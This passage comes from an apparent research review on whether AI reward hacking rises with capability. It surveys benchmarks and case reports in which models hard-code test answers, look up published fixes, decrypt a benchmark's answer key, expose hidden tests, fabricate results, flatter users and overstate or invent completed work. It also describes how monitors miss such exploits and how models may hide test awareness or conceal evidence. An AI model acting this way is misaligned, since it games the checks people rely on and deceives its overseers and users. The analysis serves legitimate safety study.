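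Zhong and colleagues counted a model as cheating only if its program passed, so a weak model that tried to cheat and failed would look honest. Gabor and colleagues saw such failed attempts from Claude Sonnet 4, which wrote programs that stored the answers to some tests but still failed others. Some of the apparent increase in cheating with capability may therefore reflect more success at cheating rather than more attempts.

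### Cheating as a drop in the score

Two other comparisons measured how far a model's score falls when a particular shortcut no longer helps.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) asked coding agents to build 30 pieces of software, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests that checked one feature at a time. Hidden tests combined the same features, as ordinary use would. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows in separate queries, while a hidden test would do both in one query. The written instructions covered everything in the hidden tests, so the researchers treated the gap between the two pass rates as a measure of reward hacking.

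Almost every agent scored close to perfect on the visible tests. Stronger models had smaller gaps between their visible and hidden test scores because they did better on the hidden tests. The gap grew with program size. Its 90th percentile rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the length of a reference solution, although length explained only about a fifth of the variation.

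Poor programming would produce the same gap, even without cheating. Code that handles each feature correctly on its own but fails when the features interact has an ordinary design fault, and stronger models should make fewer such mistakes even if they are just as inclined to cheat.

Much of the evidence from Zhao and colleagues supports this objection. When they inspected the programs, they found that deliberate exploits were rare and that the most common fault was features that didn't work together, which they say is not deliberate hacking. They also tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had built under human supervision without using these tests. The compiler couldn't have exploited the tests, but it still had a gap of 14.5 points, almost entirely because it failed to reject invalid programs.

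Making some combined tests visible gave mixed results. On the database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, which suggests that the agent could do the work but had lacked a reason to. On the compiler task, the gap grew by 25 points, and on several other tasks it barely changed. The smaller gap in more capable models is therefore better evidence that they write sounder software than that they cheat less.

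The benchmark did produce one unmistakable exploit, a simple trick by a strong model. OpenAI's Codex agent was supposed to write a compiler, but it ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search software kept the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

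Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, studied how much agents gain on SWE-bench by looking up the published fixes, a shortcut that Qwen's developers had already tried to block in training. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes how Cursor removed each project's later history and blocked most internet access, then compared the scores with those from the usual setup. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder version of the benchmark, these restrictions lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by less than 1 point and Claude Opus 4.8's by 14.1 points.

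GPT models generally lost fewer points, and their losses did not grow in the same way from one version to the next. The most capable model did not depend most on looking up answers. Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell the most, by 20.7 points, and it had scored well below Opus 4.8 even in the usual setup.

The drop in score when lookups are blocked also understates how often a strong model cheats. An automated audit of 731 attempts by Opus 4.8 found that the model had retrieved the known fix in 63% of the successful ones. It passed 87.1% of tasks, so it had looked up the answer on about 55% of all tasks. Blocking the lookups lowered its score by only 14.1 points, so it could probably have solved about three-quarters of those bugs without looking up the fix. A weaker model that looked up answers equally often would lose more points, because it would solve fewer of those bugs by itself.

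Jain also reports results for the same models at different reasoning effort settings, which come closer to isolating the effect of run-time reasoning. On a version of the benchmark with several programming languages, Opus 4.8 lost between 3.8 and 5.2 points at the three lower settings, and 8.2 and 9.1 points at the two highest. GPT-5.5's loss rose from 1.1 to 3.4 points as effort increased, while the pattern for Opus 4.7 was less regular. More reasoning may lead a model to search for the known fix, but a model that works for longer also has more chances to come across it.

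Most of these exploits were simple. In 57% of the audited attempts, Opus 4.8 found the fix on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word. Some exploits required more inference. One agent couldn't reproduce a bug, concluded that someone had already fixed it, and started looking for the fix.

### Why the benchmarks disagree

The table lists the main result from each benchmark. Exploit rates from different rows can't be compared directly because the researchers used different definitions and models.

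| Source | What counts as cheating | As capability rises | Main exception or difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Reward Hacking Benchmark* | A logged shortcut on a solvable task | Weak rise | The two Claude 4.5 models combine high success with no exploits |
| Gabor and colleagues | Stored answers or altered tests | No trend over time | Falls among Anthropic's reasoning models |
| AISI | Breaking the rules of a cybersecurity test | No trend | Only five models, all strong |
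| *Hack-Verifiable Environments* | Using a planted loophole | Little relation | Rankings change with the loophole |
| Zhong and colleagues | Passing an impossible test | Rises | Newer Claude models cheat less than Sonnet 3.7 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Gap between visible and hidden tests | Falls | Includes ordinary mistakes |
| Jain | Score lost when answers are unavailable | Rises across Claude versions | GPT models show no such rise, and Composer 2.5 has a larger gap than Opus 4.8 |

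The clearest rise and the clearest fall in cheating are partly due to how it was measured. A model can pass an impossible test only if it is capable enough to cheat successfully, so pass rates tend to rise as models improve. The gap on hidden tests includes honest failures as well as cheating, so it tends to shrink as models improve. Comparisons based on all attempts to cheat, whether or not they succeed, show weak trends or none.

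The prompt can also change the ranking. On the LiveCodeBench problems with contradictory tests, Zhong and colleagues tried four versions of the instructions. With the two loosest, GPT-5 and o3 both cheated more than 85% of the time. With the strictest, which told them to stop if a test was faulty, GPT-5 cheated 1% of the time and o3 33%. Letting models ask for human help on the SWE-bench problems cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. A single cheating rate therefore reflects how a model responds to one set of instructions as well as how inclined it is to cheat.

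### Capability and training recipe

Even a perfect measure of cheating would not separate the effect of capability from that of training, because a developer may change a model's size, its training data, the amount of reinforcement learning and the training against cheating all at once. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* makes the best attempt to hold some of these factors constant by comparing DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which have the same architecture and learned from the same initial data. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on example answers and R1-Zero with reinforcement learning. V3 used exploits 0.6% of the time and R1-Zero 13.9%, although their success rates were fairly close, at 77.8% and 81.2%.

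This is good evidence that training after the initial stage can greatly change the exploit rate without a large change in capability. It doesn't show that reinforcement learning alone caused the difference, because R1-Zero also wasn't trained on the example answers that V3 learned from. V3 may have learned from those examples to solve tasks as intended.

Thaman finds the same direction in pairs of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, but these pairs are harder to interpret. In the Anthropic pair, he treats Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the model shaped more by reinforcement learning and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the one with broader training. If he ordered the same two models by date or task success, cheating would appear to fall as models improve.

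Claude 3.7 Sonnet also cheated more than its successors in the programming benchmarks by Gabor et al. and Zhong et al. Anthropic may have trained later models against the kinds of cheating those benchmarks measure, such as storing answers and editing tests. That could also explain why the newer Claude models did worse in Cursor's comparison, where models cheated by looking up published fixes, because training against one kind of cheating may not prevent another. None of the benchmarks tests this explanation.

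Even identical later training can have different effects on different models, as EleutherAI found with GPT-OSS and Qwen 3.

The same model can also cheat unusually often in one test and at an ordinary rate in another. According to Rogero, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's software tasks more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, Sol's rate fell between those of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Researchers could separate the effects of capability and training much better if they had models of several sizes built by the same method, and versions saved at different points in training. Developers have such models but seldom release the full set.

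### Closing the loopholes

Closing the easy loopholes can also show whether released models turn to more elaborate exploits. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman tried four changes that did not alter the tasks. He limited which files the agent could read, varied the names or contents of intermediate files, checked that the agent had completed each step, and moved the grading to where the agent could not access it.

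Each of these changes alone reduced exploits by between 20% and 41.5%. Combining them reduced the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, a relative fall of 87.7%, while task success fell only slightly, from 83.2% to 82.8%. The 6.5% starting rate is higher than the 4.6% average in the main results. It lies between the averages for the standard and harder versions of the tasks, so Thaman may have combined the two.

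The large fall suggests that most of these models did not respond by finding a more elaborate exploit. But Thaman warns that his detection rules, which recognise only familiar kinds of exploit, may miss new ones. He read 50 unflagged runs and found no exploits, which suggests that missed exploits are not common, but a sample that small could miss rare ones. If 2% of unflagged runs contained an exploit, a sample of 50 would include none about a third of the time.

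In the experiments with impossible tests, Zhong and colleagues blocked Claude Opus 4.1's main method of cheating by preventing changes to the test files. A model could still write special cases or redefine equality, since neither requires editing a test. A partial fix can therefore stop crude exploits while leaving more elaborate ones available to models capable of using them. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to almost nothing, but it also worsened performance on the original, solvable problems.

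Cheating was also harder to detect on complicated tasks. Claude models acting as monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on the short problems, but only 42% to 65% on the larger ones. In one missed case, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote that behaviour contradicting its instructions was needed for compatibility with older software, and the monitor accepted the explanation. It's unclear whether Opus invented the excuse to mislead or had misunderstood the task.

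### Harder tasks and fixed tests

Thaman also made the honest work harder while leaving the available exploits unchanged. The harder versions had more data, tighter limits and additional hidden checks, and a typical honest solution took 23 commands instead of 12. The exploit rate rose for all 13 models:

| Model | Standard tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 1.8% |
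| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The increases for the two Claude models are too small to be statistically significant individually, but a rise in every model is very unlikely to be due to chance. Thaman describes a complexity threshold above which normally honest models begin to cheat, but the tests had only two levels of difficulty, so the results fit a gradual rise just as well.

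Longer chains of tasks also led to more exploits, with a sharp increase at five steps. The fifth step is the first that an agent can't fully check for itself, which may explain the increase. But each model attempted only five chains of each length, so the average rate of 8.1% at five steps amounts to about five exploits across all 13 models. That is too few to establish a sudden change.

Zhong and colleagues found the opposite with impossible tests, where models cheated more on the altered versions of easy problems than on those of hard ones. Both findings can be true because difficulty can affect a model's incentive to cheat as well as its ability to do so. Extra difficulty makes honest work less rewarding when a task is solvable. Honest work is never rewarded when the task is impossible, but a model may still have to understand a large body of code before it can make a contradictory test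 pass. Researchers therefore need to know whether a harder task has also made the exploit harder.

The effect of difficulty makes it hard to compare models' cheating rates over time. Suppose a model cheats on 20% of the tasks it can't solve and never on the others. If it can solve half of a benchmark, it cheats on 10% of the tasks. A stronger model with the same habit that can solve 90% of the benchmark would cheat on only 2%, even though it behaves the same way on tasks beyond its ability. On a new benchmark where the stronger model could solve only half the tasks, its rate would be 10%.

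Gabor and colleagues can't rule out that cheating fell among Anthropic's reasoning models because it moved to harder tasks than their benchmark contains. Elaborate exploits may move with it, since a model that can solve a problem honestly doesn't need to construct one. A fairer comparison would adjust task difficulty so that each model could solve about the same share of its tasks honestly, while keeping the exploits equally hard to find.

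## Case reports from frontier training and testing

Benchmarks mostly count exploits that researchers expected, so some of the most elaborate exploits on record come from case reports of unexpected behavior. The claim that exploits are growing more sophisticated depends heavily on these reports.

### The argument that exploits have grown more elaborate

In the review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero contrasts the accidental exploits of early systems with a series of cases from 2026. In one early exploit, a simulated body used a bug in its simulator to slide along the ground instead of learning to walk. In one of the 2026 cases, METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at tasks from an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark, using various elaborate methods to steal the grading criteria. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the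 systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on tests they had been given.

Rogero also says that several sources have seen the steps in exploits become more numerous and more complex. But the review doesn't count the steps for successive models, so the trend rests on comparing cases that involved different tasks, tools and investigators.

The 2025 essay *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* puts more weight on intent. In one example, METR asked o1-preview to make a training script run faster without changing what the script did. After a few failed attempts, the model made the script copy a reference model and add random noise to make it look as if training had taken place. In another, Anthropic asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to speed up a program. Claude made it seven times faster by legitimate means, but further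 changes failed some of the tests, so it wrote the expected values directly into the code. Both models turned to an exploit after legitimate attempts failed, and the essay reports the same sequence in many other cases.

It can be hard to tell a deliberate exploit from an accident. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, built a system to write faster programs for graphics chips, and one of its programs did no work. The reference program had left the correct answer in memory, and the new program's output reused that memory. A system that keeps whichever program scores best could retain this trick even if no model had planned it. A model's written reasoning doesn't settle whether an exploit was deliberate either. Rogero cites Thaman's finding that 72% of the exploits in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* came with an explicit rationale, but these often presented the exploit as a legitimate solution.

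The essay doesn't attribute the change to capability alone. Nearly all its examples come from models with extensive reinforcement learning, which may have taught them to persist, try unlikely solutions and think about how they are evaluated. The essay leaves open whether models that can already carry out the difficult hacks would hack more often as they became more capable.

### Reports on o3, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol

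METR observed the timing hack while testing o3 before its release, but such behaviour was uncommon overall. According to the essay, METR found that o3 tried to reward hack in 1% to 2% of its runs across two sets of tasks, one on general autonomy and the other on AI research.

Cheating can be far more common on a particular task. In a table that Rogero reprints from a June 2025 METR report, the rate was 80% both with the original instructions and after METR added "Please do not cheat." It was 95% when the prompt asked for only the methods that the task's designer had probably intended, and 70% when the prompt said "Please do not reward hack." If METR made 20 attempts per prompt, the fewest that could give exactly these percentages, the fall from 80% to 70% represents only two attempts, so the wording may have made no difference.

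The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test* reports on a run of BrowseComp in which Anthropic had several agents working together. The benchmark has 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. On one question, the model searched dozens of sites in twelve languages and processed about 30 million tokens. After hundreds of failed searches, it inferred that such an oddly specific question might come from a test. It checked known benchmarks until it identified BrowseComp, then found the encrypted answers and wrote a program to decrypt them.

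The model succeeded in this exploit on two questions (0.16%) and tried but failed on 16 others, for a total attempt rate of 1.4%. In four cases, it searched for the benchmark instead of the answer and never gave a usable reply.

Simpler shortcuts were more common in the same test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that an improved check for cheating flagged 11 unintended solutions in the run with several agents. At most two could have come from the decrypted answers, so the other nine presumably came from answers that had leaked onto the web. After Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran the 11 questions, the model still got eight right.

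Anthropic doesn't regard the behaviour as a security problem, because it hadn't restricted how the model could search. Decrypting the answers was still an exploit of the benchmark, since it let the model earn a high score without the research skill that BrowseComp is supposed to measure.

The summary by METR (2026) gives neither the number of attempts nor the rate behind GPT-5.6 Sol's record for cheating, but it does show how much the cheating affected the results. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model can complete half the time.

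| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours |

METR doesn't consider any of these estimates robust. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, only five of METR's 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or longer, so cheating on a few of the longest tasks could greatly change the estimate. The wide range therefore doesn't mean that Sol cheated on most tasks.

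METR describes two of Sol's exploits. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained code that exposed information about the hidden tests. This exploit required at least two stages, because the model had to obtain the information before it could use it. In another task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer, which is closer to copying a leaked answer.

Sol also used cruder methods. In the model's system card, quoted by R&D World, OpenAI acknowledges instances of "fabricating research results," which requires no knowledge of the software that checks those results.

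### Cheap tricks in equally recent systems

OpenAI trains the models behind ChatGPT on a weighted mix of rewards for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. In April 2025, its update to GPT-4o added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says it believes that several changes, including the new reward, together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

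Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. But flattery can make users like a model, so a trial of whether they like it is poorly suited to detecting flattery, just as a reward for being liked is poorly suited to discouraging it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway and began to withdraw it three days later.

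Flattery takes little skill, but ChatGPT's may have been partly tailored to individual users. OpenAI had seen cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user made the sycophancy worse, although it had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy in general. Memory gives a model the kind of cue that Williams and colleagues' policy used to single out susceptible people.

The goblin habit came from a reward for one personality and spread far beyond it. The "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, about 80 times the rate in other responses. OpenAI found that during training, goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the personality's prompt as with it. OpenAI also reused some model-written answers as examples for later training, which reinforced the habit. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4, although OpenAI never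 offered the Nerdy personality with GPT-5.5.

The reward tended to favour answers that mentioned goblins, but this doesn't prove that the word itself raised the reward. Those answers may also have been more playful in other ways, in which case the mentions of goblins could have spread alongside the playfulness OpenAI wanted.

More troublingly, coding agents tend to overstate their success. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, published in August 2026, used a language model to check records of 8,600 real coding sessions. It counted an agent as overselling if its messages would make a reasonable user think the work was more complete or better tested than the record showed. It classed a case as severe if the behaviour was blatant or had serious consequences.

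Severe overselling occurred in 1.8% of 4,788 sessions from a public collection and 0.1% of 3,627 sessions from Transluce's own work. In one severe case, an agent was supposed to ask a user about product decisions, but its question tool was broken and returned 16 empty replies. The agent invented a choice each time and recorded it as the user's decision. When the user objected, the agent admitted making up the choices.

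Transluce studied agents in ordinary use, so it could not identify the reward that had produced this behaviour. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* suggests that the behaviour comes from how developers grade work that is hard to check. If a grader notices a failed attempt more readily than a missing one, a model can get a higher reward by skipping a difficult part without saying so. The post reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 tended to skip the parts they were most likely to get wrong, which fits this explanation. But the explanation is informed speculation based mainly on one researcher's experience, and no experiment has confirmed it.

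The post attributes overselling to learned habits more than to any plan to deceive. When asked, Opus would typically admit immediately that it had not finished. Yet its descriptions of its work sometimes convinced AI reviewers, occasionally even those told to look for that exact type of cheating. Even a simple habit can therefore be hard for an automated evaluator to detect.

The table rates these cases on the four measures of sophistication, alongside the more elaborate exploits by Opus 4.6 and Sol.

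| Case | Steps needed | Knowledge of the evaluator | Fit to the case | Detectability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 decrypting the BrowseComp answers | Many | Which benchmark it was and how to decrypt the answers | Only BrowseComp, but any of its questions | The score can't reveal it; the record of the run can |
| Sol exposing hidden tests | At least two | That its submissions could reveal the tests | Only tasks with a similar weakness | A count of passed tests could miss it; METR detected it |
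| GPT-4o's sycophancy | One | None | Almost any conversation | Evaluations missed it, but it was clear within days of release |
| Goblins | One | None | Almost any answer | Evaluations missed it; a word count reveals it |
| Overstated success | Usually one | None | Almost any task, with details invented to suit it | The agent's summary hides it; the full record often reveals it |

### Discovered in training or improvised during a test

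The cases also differ in how the models arrived at the exploits. GPT-4o's flattery and the goblins spread because training rewarded them over many updates. A test like BrowseComp doesn't update the model, so its score could not have reinforced the exploit. According to The Decoder, Anthropic considers the BrowseComp exploit the first documented case in which a model that didn't know beforehand which benchmark it was taking identified the benchmark and then solved it. Earlier training may well have reinforced the skills involved, such as persistent searching and writing code, but it probably never rewarded this combination.

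Eighteen attempts at the same strategy are also too many to dismiss as a fluke, and they suggest that a model with these skills will fairly often think of looking for the answer key after enough failed searches. An improvised exploit like this depends directly on capability, because a model that can't work out how to decrypt the answers gains nothing from finding them. A stronger model has little advantage in flattery, since almost any chat model can flatter.

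Training can produce long exploits too. The 2025 essay describes a reasoning model that OpenAI was training to repair code. The model replaced a missing software library with a dummy version, then did the same with 19 other files until all the tests passed. The exploit was less sophisticated than its length suggests, because each step repeated the same easy trick.

A model can also improvise an exploit that becomes a habit if it succeeds during training. Training may also strengthen a more general motive, as o3's growing tendency to side with its grader suggests. To measure how much training contributes to a case like BrowseComp, a developer could give the same questions and tools to versions of the model saved at different stages of training. If the model looked for the answer key abruptly more often after reinforcement learning, while its search and coding ability changed little, that would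 suggest training had made it more willing to do so.

### Exploits that never become case reports

One well-documented case shows that a model can carry out an exploit, but gives little idea of how often it does. The number of cases also depends on how much testing people do. Suppose an old model and a new one both produce the same elaborate exploit once in 10,000 attempts. Researchers who run the old model 2,000 times have about an 18% chance of seeing it, while those who run the new one 100,000 times should see it about 10 times. The exploit would seem to have first appeared in the new model, even though both models produce it at the same rate.

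Striking cases, such as a model decrypting an answer key, are also more likely to be reported publicly than routine ones, such as a model giving an overly long answer. Rogero chose the 2026 cases to illustrate a progression, so they aren't a representative sample of what models did that year. Developers also have some control over what outsiders publish about unreleased models. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its report on Sol, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

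Larger studies of ordinary use avoid some of this bias, but they still can't establish a trend with capability. Transluce warns against comparing its rates for different models, because people used the models for different tasks. A few users can also dominate the results. For a second behaviour Transluce measured, in which an agent weakened the review of its own work without permission, almost half of the severe cases came from one person's sessions.

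Newer models also have more opportunities to do something elaborate, and opportunity seems to have mattered even for Opus 4.6. According to The Decoder, the rate of unintended solutions was 0.87% with several agents and 0.24% with one, which matches the system card's counts of 11 and 3. Those counts are small, but a higher rate with several agents is what one would expect if more searching exposed the model to more shortcuts. A fair comparison with an older model would give it the same tools and search limit.

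The most serious gap is the exploits that nobody notices. Anthropic's first check for cheating missed the three unintended solutions that the improved check added to the single-agent count, as well as three cases on Humanity's Last Exam, another benchmark. Sakana AI released its results without detecting the program that did no work, which independent researchers found afterward. The goblins went unexplained for months, although a simple word search could find them. A habit of slanting answers more subtly, with no telltale word, could have lasted much longer.

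If the exploits that escape detection are mostly the sophisticated ones, published cases will understate how elaborate exploits have become. METR raises this possibility in its report on Sol. It is somewhat reassured that Sol's misbehaviour was fairly overt and that OpenAI detected and reported it. But it says it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. The incidents OpenAI shared with METR included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

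Another finding weakens METR's reassurance. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that Apollo Research found Sol said far less often than GPT-5.5 that it was being tested. Sol may have recognised fewer tests, or it may have recognised them without saying so. Recognising fewer tests probably doesn't fully explain the difference, because METR's own evaluation found that Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoning about the test environment.

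A monitor that reads a model's reasoning may catch a complicated exploit but miss a simple one. METR (2025) studied models that could use clues to reach an answer. When a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, that reasoning almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to detect the clue's use. This advantage may hold only until training against the monitor teaches the model to hide its intentions.

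Omissions are also difficult to detect because confirming one means checking the entire session. Transluce found that this made agents that left out a failure harder to identify than agents that made a false claim. Its count of overselling may therefore miss some of the simplest cases, in which an agent skipped part of the work and never mentioned it.

Researchers can estimate how many exploits a monitor misses by testing it on cases where they already know what happened. METR (2025) released MALT, a set of such cases, because public examples from realistic agent tasks were lacking. It contains 10,919 records of agents at work, labelled for behaviours such as reward hacking and deliberate underperformance. A monitor's results on these records can show which kinds of exploit it tends to miss, but only among kinds that someone has already recognised.
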